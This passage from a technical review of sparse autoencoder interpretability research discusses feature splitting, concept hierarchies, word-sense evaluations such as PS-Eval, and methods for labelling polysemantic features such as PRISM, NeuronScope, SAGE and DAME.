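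Later variants are designed to make the core more stable or the nesting stricter. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes seven cycles of training. After each cycle, the researchers kept the smallest set of latents that accounted for 90% of the measured influence on the model's next-token predictions, then started again with those latents' encoder weights frozen. The final 197 latents, which had survived the last two selections, remained useful after retraining, whereas the latents in a random core of the same size almost stopped activating. This is some evidence for a reusable core, but each new SAE was given the weights from the previous one rather than learning them again from scratch.

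In *Digging Deeper* (2026), a narrow latent can contribute only when its parent is active, much as in the nested code above. *Tree SAE* adds a requirement about direction, because some pairs of latents fired together like parent and child but had unrelated meanings.

### The case for one true list

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that the instability of SAEs is compatible with a single list of features. They start from an assumption behind most SAE research, that a model's activations are sums of a few directions from a fixed list. Suppose the list has $M$ directions and no input uses more than $K$ of them. They prove that, if the inputs are varied enough, no other list of $M$ directions can produce the same activations using at most $K$ at a time. No list of any size can produce them using fewer than $K$ at a time, and any shorter list must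 use at least $2K$ on some input.

"Varied enough" is a demanding condition because every combination of $K$ features has to occur, and their relative strengths have to vary freely. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a model represents three colours and three shapes, and a wide SAE learns nine latents for the combinations instead of six for the separate properties. If no shape is both red and blue, and each property is either present or absent, the condition fails and the theorem doesn't rule out the nine latents. Peng and colleagues point out that the theorem also doesn't show that any real model has such a list.

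They also prove that an SAE too narrow for the whole list will still learn the most common entries if the number of active latents is set correctly. Features found by a narrow SAE should therefore reappear in every wider one. To test this, they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a close match in all five wider SAEs, by the 0.7 similarity threshold that Leask and colleagues used for GPT-2.

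Peng and colleagues' result is compatible with Leask and colleagues' finding that 43% of a wider SAE's latents were novel, meaning missing from the narrower one. Peng and colleagues counted how many of the narrower SAE's latents survived in the wider one. Both figures would be high if widening an SAE only added latents.

Their theory also predicts that a broad feature lost to splitting will return in a wide enough SAE. They tested this with letter prefixes. In a 512-latent SAE, one latent for "a" caught 96% of the cases beginning with "ab". In a 2,048-latent SAE, the best latent for "a" caught only 24% of them, because a separate "ab" latent caught the others. In the 131,072-latent SAE, the "a" latent caught 95%, even though there was also an "ab" latent. However, the widest SAE was allowed 128 active latents at a time, while the narrower two were allowed only 32. When the researchers gave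 the narrower SAEs the same allowance, the dip disappeared. The loss seems to have been caused more by too tight a limit on active latents than by the width itself.

These results make it less likely that splitting continues indefinitely. But about 30% of the latents had no consistent match. The findings also may not carry over to most SAE research, which uses token-by-token activations, because an embedding model produces one vector for a whole text. The experiments did not estimate $M$ either. Peng and colleagues used the latents of their widest SAE as stand-ins for the true units, and those latents might split further in a wider SAE.

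Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that two SAEs with the same list of directions can still differ in which latents fire. Suppose the list contains "red", "triangle" and "red triangle". One SAE can represent a red triangle with the first two latents and another with the third, and both can reconstruct it perfectly. Nelson and colleagues show that the firings are nearly determined if directions that occur together in practice are close to perpendicular, among other conditions. Their modified SAE was more stable across training runs than a standard top-k SAE. They treat stability as a minimum requirement, because results that change between runs can't all be the true list, while results that stay the same could still be wrong.

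### Whether the features form a hierarchy

If broad and narrow features are both real, there may be no single correct number of features, just as the number of places in France depends on whether you count regions, towns or streets. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent-and-child pairs in one of their widest SAEs, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. Their SAEs had no nesting built in, so the training method didn't impose these relations.

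In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) reported less encouraging results. They tested six SAE designs on image models, checking, for example, whether the parent fires whenever the child does and whether the child is more specific. Most of the hierarchies had little beyond two levels. The exception was a type of Matryoshka SAE that varies the number of active latents instead of the width.

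Several designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, also showed a milder form of absorption. The parent and child fired together, but the parent tended to fire more weakly when the child fired more strongly. Forcing latents into a tree doesn't make the tree meaningful. In an SAE with the hierarchy built in, children fired consistently with their parents but were often more abstract than their parents or had no clear meaning.

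One of the hierarchies had a general "pool" latent above narrower ones for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. The image model had learned from pictures paired with text, and Grandien and colleagues attribute the grouping to the shared word. The grouping may describe the model accurately, but it is a mistake as a hierarchy of concepts, since most dictionaries would list the water and the game as separate words. A strict tree also has no good place for "red triangle", which belongs under both "red" and "triangle".

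### Evidence that would separate the views

Leask and colleagues expect wider SAEs to contain more combined latents because of the pressure for sparsity. Peng and colleagues expect the combinations to disappear once an SAE is wide enough and has enough active latents. The results so far are mixed. Bussmann and colleagues found that the latents of Batch TopK SAEs shared more with one another as width increased, but those SAEs had only 22 to 32 active latents per token, which may have been too few. In Peng and colleagues' SAEs, the typical similarity between letter-prefix latents fell from 0.144 to 0.008 as width rose from 32,768 to 131,072, but the number of active latents also doubled.

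A better experiment would vary the width and the number of active latents separately, on the token-by-token activations of a language model, and train a meta-SAE on each result. It would also include a comparison with random directions, to show how much a meta-SAE can explain when there is no structure to find. If there is one true list of features, then at some setting the meta-SAE should no longer be able to split the latents into smaller parts, and still wider SAEs should add almost nothing new. If features instead form a hierarchy, the same parents and children should appear in separate training runs and in SAE designs with no nesting built in, and changing a parent's direction inside the model should affect the cases covered by all its children.

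Agreement among SAEs would not quite be enough to show that there is a correct number of features, because they all assume that activations are sums of a few directions, and that assumption could explain the agreement. Methods that don't make it would also have to find the same units, and SAEs would have to recover the known features of models like the chess-playing one more fully than they do now. If the units keep changing with the width, the penalty and the training text, however well researchers tune the SAEs, then the number of features would depend on the purpose of the analysis, as Kilgarriff thought the number of word senses did.

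## Do a model's features follow the senses of words?

Researchers can judge how an SAE divides meanings by comparing its latents with divisions that people made for another purpose, such as dictionary senses. If "space" means the region beyond the atmosphere in one sentence and a gap between teeth in another, they can check whether the same latent fires on both. In published tests, some SAEs separate such senses better than chance, while others barely separate them.

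### Word senses as directions

Researchers found word senses in simpler language systems before they applied SAEs to language models. Those systems gave each word one embedding, a list of numbers that stayed the same in every sentence. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, showed that the embedding of a word with several senses is roughly a weighted sum:

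$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{tie (clothing)}} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{tie (drawn match)}} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{tie (fasten)}}$$

In their theory, a sense's weight is the share of the word's uses that have that sense. To test this, they chose random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with one made-up word, and trained embeddings for the made-up words. With ten pairs, the predicted and learned embeddings had a cosine similarity of about 0.9.

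Arora and colleagues then looked for a set of directions from which they could approximately rebuild every word's embedding, using at most five for each word. About 2,000 directions worked best. The ones for "tie" lay close to words such as "trousers", "goalless" and "cables", but one lay close to "soprano", which they counted as a mistake. Because all words share the same 2,000 directions, each stands for a topic such as clothing rather than one sense of one word. They called the directions too coarse to represent word senses, since WordNet has far more than 2,000 senses.

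In a transformer, a word's activations change with its context. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, followed one feature through the layers of the language model BERT. At the input, it fired on "left" in any sense. By layer 4, its strongest firings were all on "left" meaning departed. A classifier that used only this feature's strength separated the verb "left" from other uses with an F1 score of 96.5%, about as well as a BERT model trained to tag parts of speech. But separating verbs from other uses is fairly easy, and it doesn't distinguish "left the room" from "left broke".

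### One word in two contexts

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into PS-Eval, a test for SAEs, in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*. It has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same sense in both sentences in half of the pairs, and different senses in the other half. For each sentence, they find the latent that fires most strongly on the shared word. A good SAE should have the same strongest latent for both sentences when the sense is the same, and a different one when the sense changes.

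Recall is the share of same-sense pairs that have the same strongest latent. Specificity is the share of different-sense pairs that have different strongest latents. The F1 score combines recall with precision, which is the share of pairs with the same strongest latent that have the same sense.

An SAE that can't distinguish senses could still score highly on recall or specificity. If the same latent were always the strongest, recall would be 1, specificity 0 and F1 0.67. If the strongest latent were picked at random, specificity would be almost 1 and recall almost 0. In both cases, the SAE would classify half the pairs correctly.

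| Public SAE for | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The Gemma SAE had the same strongest latent for 74% of same-sense pairs and 70% of different-sense pairs, so the sense made almost no difference. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that SAE settings need tuning for each model. They also acknowledge that the strongest latent may be unrelated to the word's meaning, so the test misses a latent for the sense if it is only the second strongest.

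Widening the SAE at layer 4 of GPT-2 small raised accuracy from 0.60 with 6,144 latents to 0.67 with 49,152, but accuracy fell to 0.66 with 98,304. At layer 6, accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.67 and was still rising at the largest width.

In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) found no such benefit when they examined all the latents that fired regularly on a word. They called a latent sense-blind if it fired about equally strongly for two of the word's senses. In a GPT-2 SAE with about 32,000 latents, 18% to 32% of the active latents were sense-blind, depending on the layer. With four times as many latents, the range was 22% to 33%.

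A latent for nouns should ignore the difference between two senses of "bank", so these percentages are not failure rates. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that sense-blind latents do have a single meaning, but that it is a word form rather than a concept. However, a single word form can't explain their main example, a latent that was sense-blind for 232 different words and fired on nearly half of all inputs.

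### Better reconstruction, worse separation

Researchers developed top-k and JumpReLU SAEs to reconstruct activations more accurately for a given number of active latents. In Minegishi and colleagues' test, both designs had lower F1 scores than the original ReLU design.

| Design | F1, layer 4 | F1, layer 6 | Recall, layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.762 | 0.751 | 0.903 |
| JumpReLU | 0.667 | 0.620 | 0.995 |
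| Top-k, 384 active | 0.655 | 0.599 | 0.620 |
| Top-k, 96 active | 0.649 | 0.620 | 0.881 |

F1 is a poor basis for ranking these SAEs. At layer 4, the JumpReLU SAE got the same F1 as an SAE with one dominant latent would, and with a recall of 0.995 it behaved much like one. The top-k SAE with 384 active latents had a lower F1 but was much more useful. Its precision and recall imply that it separated 73% of the different-sense pairs and classified 67% of all pairs correctly. That accuracy is close to the 66% reported for a ReLU SAE of the same width, although the ReLU SAE's F1 and recall imply an accuracy of about 72%. At layer 6, the top-k SAE's accuracy drops to about 52%, and the ReLU SAE is clearly ahead.

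These SAEs were also unusually dense. The ReLU SAE had an average of 531 active latents, for a model with 768 activations per token, whereas most of the SAEs in earlier sections had 100 or fewer. The results support Minegishi and colleagues' conclusion that an SAE with better reconstruction need not separate senses better, but they are much weaker evidence about which design to choose at ordinary levels of sparsity.

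Minegishi and colleagues also found that specificity rose from about the sixth layer onwards, although reconstruction got worse there. Specificity was higher for the attention output than for the MLP output or the residual stream. They concluded that deeper layers and attention help to distinguish senses. However, random latents also have high specificity, and the attention SAE had a lower F1 than the other two. Its strongest latents may simply have differed within most pairs, whether or not the senses did.

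Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, studied the activations directly in three models. A word's activations in two contexts differed most in the middle layers and became more alike again in the late ones, but the model's next-token predictions differed most at the end. When Scott and colleagues copied late-layer activations from one context into the other, the predictions changed to match. A difference in sense can therefore greatly affect the output even at a layer where the activations look fairly similar.

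### Whose senses?

PS-Eval's sentence pairs come from *WiC* (Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2018), which took example sentences from WordNet and two other dictionaries. A pair counts as "same sense" if a dictionary lists both examples under one sense. To avoid very fine distinctions, *WiC* removed pairs whose senses were neighbours in WordNet's network or belonged to the same broad category, so PS-Eval tests fairly coarse senses. Even so, people who saw no list of senses matched the remaining labels only 80% of the time. On a sample of the removed pairs, they matched 57%, when guessing would give 50%.

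One of its same-sense pairs uses "space" for an opening in the jungle and for the gap between someone's teeth. A lexicographer who prefers fine distinctions could reasonably list these as two senses, but an SAE that separated them would get a lower score.

Language models have the same difficulty when nobody tells them how finely to divide senses. *WiC is Not WSD* (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) asked six open models whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. On a new set of finely divided senses, average accuracy rose from 67.7% to 71.9% when the prompt listed the possible senses. The definitions also gave the models extra information, so the gain may not all come from knowing how finely to divide the senses. Annotators then reviewed 140 of the models' errors on these pairs and judged the model correct in 76 of them. Some of an SAE's errors on PS-Eval are probably disagreements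 of this kind too.

### Penalising latents made of shared parts

Minegishi and colleagues tested SAEs after training. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, instead tried to make latents less blended during training, with the help of a meta-SAE, the kind of small second SAE that Leask and colleagues had used to break latents into parts. The main SAE pays a penalty for every latent whose direction the small one can rebuild:

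$$\text{penalty} = \text{average over latents } i \text{ of } \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i - \hat{\mathbf{d}}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the latent's direction, $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i$ is the small SAE's reconstruction of it, and $\sigma^2$ sets how quickly the penalty falls as the error grows. The penalty is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and almost 0 for a very poor one. Training alternates between the two SAEs, with ten steps for the main one and then five for the small one. The small SAE has only 1,800 latents, compared with 20,480 in the main SAE, so it must build its reconstructions from parts that many of the main SAE's latents share.

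On GPT-2 large, joint training lowered co-occurrence (how strongly two latents' firings correlate, on average) by 7.5% compared with an ordinary SAE. The average fuzzing score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, but reconstruction error also rose, by 9.3%. A stronger penalty raised both co-occurrence and reconstruction error.

Lower co-occurrence doesn't always mean less blending. In the earlier example, concepts A and B each occur on 10% of tokens and occur together on 5%. If the SAE has one latent for each concept, their firings have a correlation of 0.44. If it instead has latents for A only, B only and both, no two of them ever fire together, and each correlation is about −0.05, but one latent now combines two concepts. Levinson's penalty should discourage that latent, because its direction is the sum of the other two, but we can't tell from the co-occurrence figure whether it has.

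The fuzzing gain is statistically clear but small. In this version of the test, a judge sees two excerpts and has to pick the real one. In the other, random tokens replace those where the latent fired most strongly. Scores run from −1 to 1, so the gain is equivalent to picking correctly 62.4% of the time instead of 61.5%. Joint training gave the higher score in 51.6% of matched pairs of latents.

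Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, give a reason to expect some loss of accuracy when each latent stands for one concept. In their simplified model, concepts are either present or absent and have perpendicular directions. If every latent stands for one concept, the average reconstruction error plus the average number of active latents equals the average number of concepts present. With three concepts present on average and two latents allowed to be active, the error is at least 1, while latents that blend concepts can have a lower error.

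### "Too", "let" and "cookies"

Levinson looked for single latents in the ordinary SAE that had become several latents under joint training. The first two cases below come from GPT-2 large, and the other two come from Gemma 2 9B, where training had not fully converged.

| Word | Score of merged latent | Scores of successors | Average of successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| "too" | 0.727 | excess 0.681; "also" 0.174 | 0.43 |
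| "let" | 0.641 | suggestion 0.646; change of topic 0.273; permission 0.497 | 0.47 |
| "cookies" | 0.493 | food 0.548; web 0.345 and 0.541 | 0.48 |
| "flash" | 0.602 | sudden event 0.363; Adobe software 0.725 | 0.54 |

All four merged latents had higher fuzzing scores than the average of their successors, and the merged "too" latent had the highest score in the table. These results don't fit Levinson's argument for using fuzzing as a check on blending, which is that nobody can write a coherent description that predicts when a latent with two unrelated concepts will fire.

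The merged latent's label left out a major use of "too". It mentioned only excess, as in "too hot", but the latent's firings correlated slightly more with the "also" successor (0.799) than with the excess successor (0.710). The label could still score well because the altered excerpts had lost the word "too" where the latent fired, so a judge could pick the excerpt that still contained the word without considering its sense.

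The same shortcut was available for the "also" latent, so its score of 0.174 needs another explanation. The latent may often fire on something other than "too", or its label may describe the wrong contexts. A narrow use may also be harder to describe.

Blended latents may still score badly when their triggers share no word, like those of the neuron in the first section that fired on Korean text and HTTP requests. The four cases are also a tiny, selected sample, so they don't contradict the small average gain. But they show that a latent can blend two senses of one word and score very well. Mencattini and colleagues tested several measures of blending on SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma, and found that label scores from language models did worse than far simpler measures. A higher fuzzing score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE's latents are less blended.

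The published correlations also suggest that some of the splits were incomplete. If two latents never fire on the same token, the squares of their correlations with a third latent can add up to at most about 1. For the two "too" latents, the sum is 0.710² + 0.799² = 1.14. For the food latent and the first web latent for "cookies", it is 0.741² + 0.875² = 1.31. Both sums exceed 1, so the latents in each pair must sometimes fire together. The web latent is also labelled as responding more weakly to food. For "let", the sum over all three successors is 0.90, so those latents could be fully separate.

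Both SAEs had the same number of latents, so an extra latent for "too" left one fewer for something else. Levinson searched for senses that joint training had separated, but not for senses it had merged. Running PS-Eval on both SAEs would show whether joint training separates more senses overall.

### Features that are not about single words

A test built on word senses covers only a small part of what features represent. In BERT's later layers, Yun and colleagues found features for strings of adjectives and for measurements followed by a conversion in brackets. The latent for errors in code, described in the first section, responds to many different tokens, so it doesn't correspond to a sense of any one word.

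PS-Eval also tests only whether an SAE separates different uses of the same word. It doesn't test whether "lie" and "deceive" activate the same latent, which matters just as much for a feature labelled "deception". Ait Hou and Hwa compared neuron activations in nine models and found that, in all nine, they were more alike for the same word with two meanings than for two words with the same meaning.

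A passage can also describe deception or be deceptive without using any word for deception. To test a "deception" latent the way PS-Eval tests "space", researchers would need pairs of passages that people had sorted by kind of deception, and those people would first have to agree on the kinds.

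## How can a label state that a feature has several meanings?

Automated labelling usually gives each feature one short description. If the feature has unrelated triggers, the description may name one and miss the rest, or be so general that it also fits text on which the feature never fires. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a feature that fires only on mentions of Socrates and mentions of Los Angeles. Suppose each accounts for half of the firings, and a perfect judge takes the detection test from the first section, with 100 excerpts where the feature fires and 100 where it doesn't. Suppose also that 30 of the excerpts where it doesn't fire name some person or place.

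| Label | Firings recognised | Other excerpts rejected | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Socrates" | 50 | 100 | 75% |
| "names of people and places" | 100 | 70 | 85% |
| "Socrates or Los Angeles" | 100 | 100 | 100% |

The vague label scores higher than the narrow one only because most random text contains no names. If all 100 of the other excerpts named people or places, the vague label's score would fall to 50%, while "Socrates" would stay at 75%. A label that lists both triggers is neither too vague nor too narrow, and several groups have written programs to produce such lists.

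### PRISM groups the excerpts first

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, describe a method with four steps:

1. Run the model on web text and collect 1,000 excerpts, up to 512 tokens long, from the 1% with the highest average activation.
2. Convert each excerpt to an embedding, then use k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the excerpts into five groups of similar texts.
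3. Show a language model the 20 strongest excerpts in each group, with the most active tokens marked, and ask what they have in common.
4. Measure how similar the five descriptions are to one another, and average over all the pairs. A low average suggests several meanings.

The method fixes the number of groups at five before anyone looks at the feature. When Kopf and colleagues tried it on a feature that fires on units of time, nearly all of the five descriptions mentioned units of time. A feature with eight unrelated triggers would also get five descriptions, so some would have to cover more than one trigger. The embedding covers the whole excerpt, so the groups may reflect the subject of the text more than the tokens on which the feature fires.

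The average similarity is meant to show whether the five descriptions amount to one meaning or several, but it doesn't show how many meanings there are. Suppose two descriptions of the same meaning have a similarity of 0.9 and two unrelated descriptions have a similarity of 0.3. A feature with two unrelated meanings scores 0.66 if the descriptions split four to one between them, and 0.54 if they split three to two. A feature with five loosely related uses also scores 0.66 if each pair of descriptions has a similarity of 0.66.

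Kopf and colleagues tested the descriptions on about 60 features from each of four models. A language model wrote ten texts to fit each description. The score is the probability that one of these texts activates the feature more than a random text does, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Features | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, average of five | Earlier method, one description |
|---|---|---|---|
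| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Comparing the best of five descriptions with a single one is unfair, because picking the best of five raises the score even when the descriptions were written for other neurons. When Kopf and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL neurons mismatched descriptions, the average score was 0.52, but the best of five averaged 0.65, about what the earlier method scored with one genuine description. The real best-of-five score was much higher, at 0.85, so at least some of PRISM's descriptions are informative. But if a neuron had five meanings, all five descriptions should score well, and on average they scored no better than the single description.

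The score of 0.43 for Gemma latents is worse than guessing, possibly because the scoring formula gives no credit for ties. A sparse latent can be inactive on both texts, and this tie counts against the description.

For Llama neurons, the five descriptions were often almost as different from one another as five descriptions chosen at random. Those neurons may have many meanings, but the descriptions hardly predicted what activated them, so the descriptions may differ because many are wrong.

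The only human check involved one co-author and six features. The co-author and the language model both found many meanings for one neuron, including special occasions and US presidents. But the co-author's other labels included "separation" and "encryption", while the model's included "recollection" and "personal experiences". Two annotators can therefore agree that a feature has many meanings without agreeing on all of them.

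### NeuronScope groups the descriptions

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) groups descriptions of the excerpts instead of the excerpts themselves. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the excerpts on which a neuron fires most strongly and drafts broad descriptions that include every plausible trigger. It then splits the drafts into sentences with one condition each. A clustering program called HDBSCAN groups similar sentences, and each group counts as one meaning. GPT-4o then rewrites a representative sentence from each group for up to five rounds, keeping the versions that best predict the neuron's activations.

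HDBSCAN determines the number of groups itself, but the result still depends on earlier choices. The splitting prompt specifies "all distinct semantic activation conditions", so a wordier draft can produce more meanings from the same firings. The researchers also set the minimum group size to two, and HDBSCAN can leave out a sentence that resembles no other, so a real trigger might disappear if only one sentence mentions it.

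Liu and colleagues analysed the 200 neurons that fired most often in each of four layers per model. They found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Neurons that fire less often may have fewer meanings.

Rewriting the descriptions raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by about 0.05 to 0.10. The grouping had already fixed the number of meanings, so this improvement isn't evidence that the number is right. It also doesn't show that several descriptions predict activations better than one, because the comparison was with the same method without the rewriting.

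NeuronScope's published examples suggest that it sometimes splits meanings too finely. An earlier method had described one Llama neuron as responding to certain US cities, including Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often near a mention of a university. NeuronScope listed three meanings for it: the token "Rolla", towns known for particular institutions or events, and any populated place in the world. Rolla fits both broader descriptions, so the three may describe one meaning at different levels of detail.

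The paper also follows another neuron through every step. Three drafts became sixteen sentences and then six meanings. Some of the six are near-duplicates. One is the "#" that begins a Python comment and another is the start of a comment line, while faulty code and unfinished code are listed separately. The list also omits calculation, a possible trigger that was the entire subject of the first draft.

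### SAGE tests competing explanations

PRISM and NeuronScope start from text that already activated the feature. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds experiments on new text. OpenAI's GPT-5 reads the ten excerpts that activate the feature most strongly and proposes four explanations. For each explanation, it writes text that should activate the feature, and the program measures whether the text does. GPT-5 then accepts the explanation, rejects it, revises it, or keeps it and tries a different text. If it accepts several explanations that don't overlap, the final label lists them all.

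These experiments can show that a label is too broad. The existing label for one feature in Qwen3-4B described English contractions ending in "n't", but the feature fired on "can't" and not on "won't" or "don't". Another feature fired on locks in Python, C++ and Java code but not on "He turned the lock on the door."

Han and colleagues compared SAGE's labels with Neuronpedia's on 120 features from three models. One score measures how well a label can be used to write text that activates the feature. Averaged over the twelve layers tested, it rose from 0.30 with Neuronpedia's labels to 0.59 with SAGE's. The other score measures how well a label predicts activations on unseen text, and it rose less, from 0.64 to 0.71.

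The larger gain is weak evidence about whether the labels are complete. Someone given only the label "Socrates" for the invented feature at the start of this section could write activating text every time and never discover that the feature also activates on Los Angeles. Using the label to predict activations on unseen text would reveal the omission if that text included Los Angeles.

SAGE's starting settings also limit how many meanings it can find. It may miss a trigger that doesn't appear in the ten excerpts where the feature fires most strongly, and its four initial explanations may be too few for a feature with six triggers. GPT-5 decides what counts as a separate pattern. For a feature that fires on "terrestrial", the label has a separate entry for weaker firing on "aquatic" when both words appear in the same list. Someone who preferred broader meanings could cover both with "types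 of habitat".

### Why good scores don't show that a feature has one meaning

Zhang and Wang argue that ordinary label scores measure whether someone can describe a feature's triggers, not how many triggers it has. Suppose a feature fires on Socrates, Los Angeles, Korean text, HTTP requests and academic citations. A perfect judge given a label listing all five will score 100% on detection, just as it would with the label "Arabic script" for a feature that fires only on Arabic script. The average score could therefore be high even if every feature had several unrelated meanings.

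Their remedy is to keep labels short, so that the labeller has to look for one coherent concept. They asked for at most 15 words, but the five triggers above can be listed in only ten. The labels they got were also longer than requested, averaging about 23 words.

They also tested longer word limits for labels on 28 SAEs. Raising the limit from 15 words to 60 increased the average label length from 23 words to 35, and the judge's accuracy on their own test, described below, rose from 57.3% to 60.2%. Most of the judge's mistakes remained, so lack of space was not their main cause.

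A score could still provide some evidence if researchers compared the best single-concept label with the best list. In the opening example, "Socrates" scored 75% and the list scored 100%, so one narrow concept was not enough. But someone must decide which labels name a single concept. If "deception" counts as one, a latent for fictional liars and scam warnings may need only that label.

### Five criteria for a set of features

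Zhang and Wang set out five criteria for a useful set of features:

- **Completeness:** every concept has a feature.
- **Non-redundancy:** no concept has more than one feature.
- **Monosemanticity:** no feature represents more than one concept.
- **No dead units:** every feature is in use.
- **Sparsity:** few features are active on any one input, so that a person can read the resulting explanation.

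They call a set that meets these criteria an atomic interpretable unit basis. "Atomic" means only that the chosen explanation doesn't divide the features further, which is a weaker condition than Leask and colleagues set.

The first four criteria together require exactly one feature per concept. An SAE with too few latents must omit or combine concepts, while one with too many must have unused or duplicate latents. But the correct number of latents depends on the list of concepts, and Zhang and Wang say that researchers must first decide on that list at a stated level of detail.

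The same SAE can be judged differently depending on the list of concepts it is compared with. The first section described three latents, for liars in fiction, scam warnings and the model's own false statements. If the list has one concept, "deception", these latents are redundant. If it has a separate concept for each, the latents match it perfectly, and a single "deception" latent that covers all three would be polysemantic.

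In an SAE for the small model Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "they" and another on "he" or "she". Their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.76, and Zhang and Wang count any pair at or above 0.7 as redundant. But when they showed a language model the contexts where each latent fires, it identified one as plural third-person pronouns and the other as singular. The latents are duplicates if the list of concepts has a single entry for third-person pronouns, but not if it separates singular from plural.

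### DAME and the most active features

Zhang and Wang's own test is called DAME, for Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation. Most benchmarks give every feature equal weight, although a few features account for much of the activity. A latent's dominance on a token is its share of the total activation:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

If three latents fire with strengths of 6, 3 and 1, their dominances, or shares of the total, are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. DAME ranks latents by average dominance, divides them into four equal groups, and tests 20 from each. A judge reads a latent's label and three excerpts, then ranks the excerpts by how strongly the latent fires. Guessing gives the right order one time in six.

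DAME reports each group separately, along with an overall average weighted by dominance. For example, if a latent with 3% of the activation scores 50% and one with 1% scores 70%, the ordinary average is 60% but the weighted average is 55%.

Across more than 600 SAEs, the judge ranked the excerpts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The judge was less accurate on the dominant latents in about 65% of the SAEs. These latents were also more often redundant, with a median of 1.64 times the average number of near-duplicate directions.

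| SAE design | Most dominant quarter | Difference from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 61.5% | −5.9 points |
| Top-k | 59.2% | −5.1 points |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | −4.0 points |
| P-anneal | 67.1% | −3.2 points |
| ReLU | 60.5% | −1.1 points |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | +1.1 points |
| Gated | 60.8% | +1.7 points |

The differences for JumpReLU and gated SAEs were not statistically significant. Zhang and Wang suggest that these SAEs had too many active latents for a fair test. The typical gated SAE had more active latents per token than the model had activations.

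The size of the gap is uncertain. On six SAEs, it ranged from 3 to 19 points depending on which language models wrote and judged the labels. In larger Qwen3 models, at most half of the SAEs had a gap in the expected direction, compared with 75% for Gemma-2-9B.

Zhang and Wang interpret the gap as a sign that dominant latents are less monosemantic, but they acknowledge that DAME doesn't count meanings. The label "Arabic script", for instance, can correctly name a latent's only trigger, yet the judge can't use it to tell which Arabic text makes the latent fire strongly and which moderately. In a test on 80 artificial features, DAME always scored a correct label above one that swapped the strong and moderate cases, while yes-or-no tests did so for at most 22. This is a real advantage, but both labels named the same triggers, so the test didn't measure whether DAME can detect several meanings.

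### Testing the methods on a known number of meanings

Zhang and Wang also trained SAEs on artificial data with 128 known concepts. They scored each latent on whether the same concept was consistently present when it fired. A latent that fires only with that concept scores 1, and one that fires regardless of it scores about 0. Dominant latents scored slightly lower than the rest. But even SAEs with exactly 128 latents averaged only about 0.10, so matching the number of latents to the number of concepts did not produce one latent per concept. The experiment tested the SAEs and did not test methods for writing labels.

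The published comparisons for PRISM, NeuronScope and SAGE measure how well descriptions predict or produce a feature's firings. They don't test whether the methods find the right number of meanings when that number is known. Kopf and colleagues leave the effect of changing the number of groups to future work, and Liu and colleagues report results for only one minimum group size.

The invented similarities from the PRISM example suggest how much such settings could affect the count. Suppose a researcher counts two descriptions as one meaning when their similarity exceeds a threshold. For the feature with two unrelated meanings, any threshold between 0.3 and 0.9 correctly gives two meanings. For the feature with five loosely related uses, a threshold of 0.6 gives one meaning and a threshold of 0.7 gives five. The count is stable for something like a homonym but depends almost entirely on the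 threshold when the uses are related.

Researchers could test labeling methods directly by combining features whose labels are already well established. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with a language model trained to describe a latent from its direction alone. Given several directions at once, the model wrote one explanation that combined their meanings. Researchers could likewise pool the excerpts from two latents, much as Arora and colleagues replaced pairs of words with one made-up word, and count the meanings each method reports.

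If one latent fired only on Socrates and the other only on Los Angeles, a good method should report two meanings. If one fired on liars in fiction and the other on scam warnings, the researchers would know they had pooled two latents but would still have to decide whether "deception" was an acceptable answer.

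## How reliable are feature labels, and do they tell features apart?

People who check a feature's label agree well on whether it is plausible and on which texts should make the feature fire. There seems to be no published study of whether they agree on how many meanings the feature has. The same few words may also correctly describe dozens of features, so an accurate label may not tell them apart.

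### What people have agreed on

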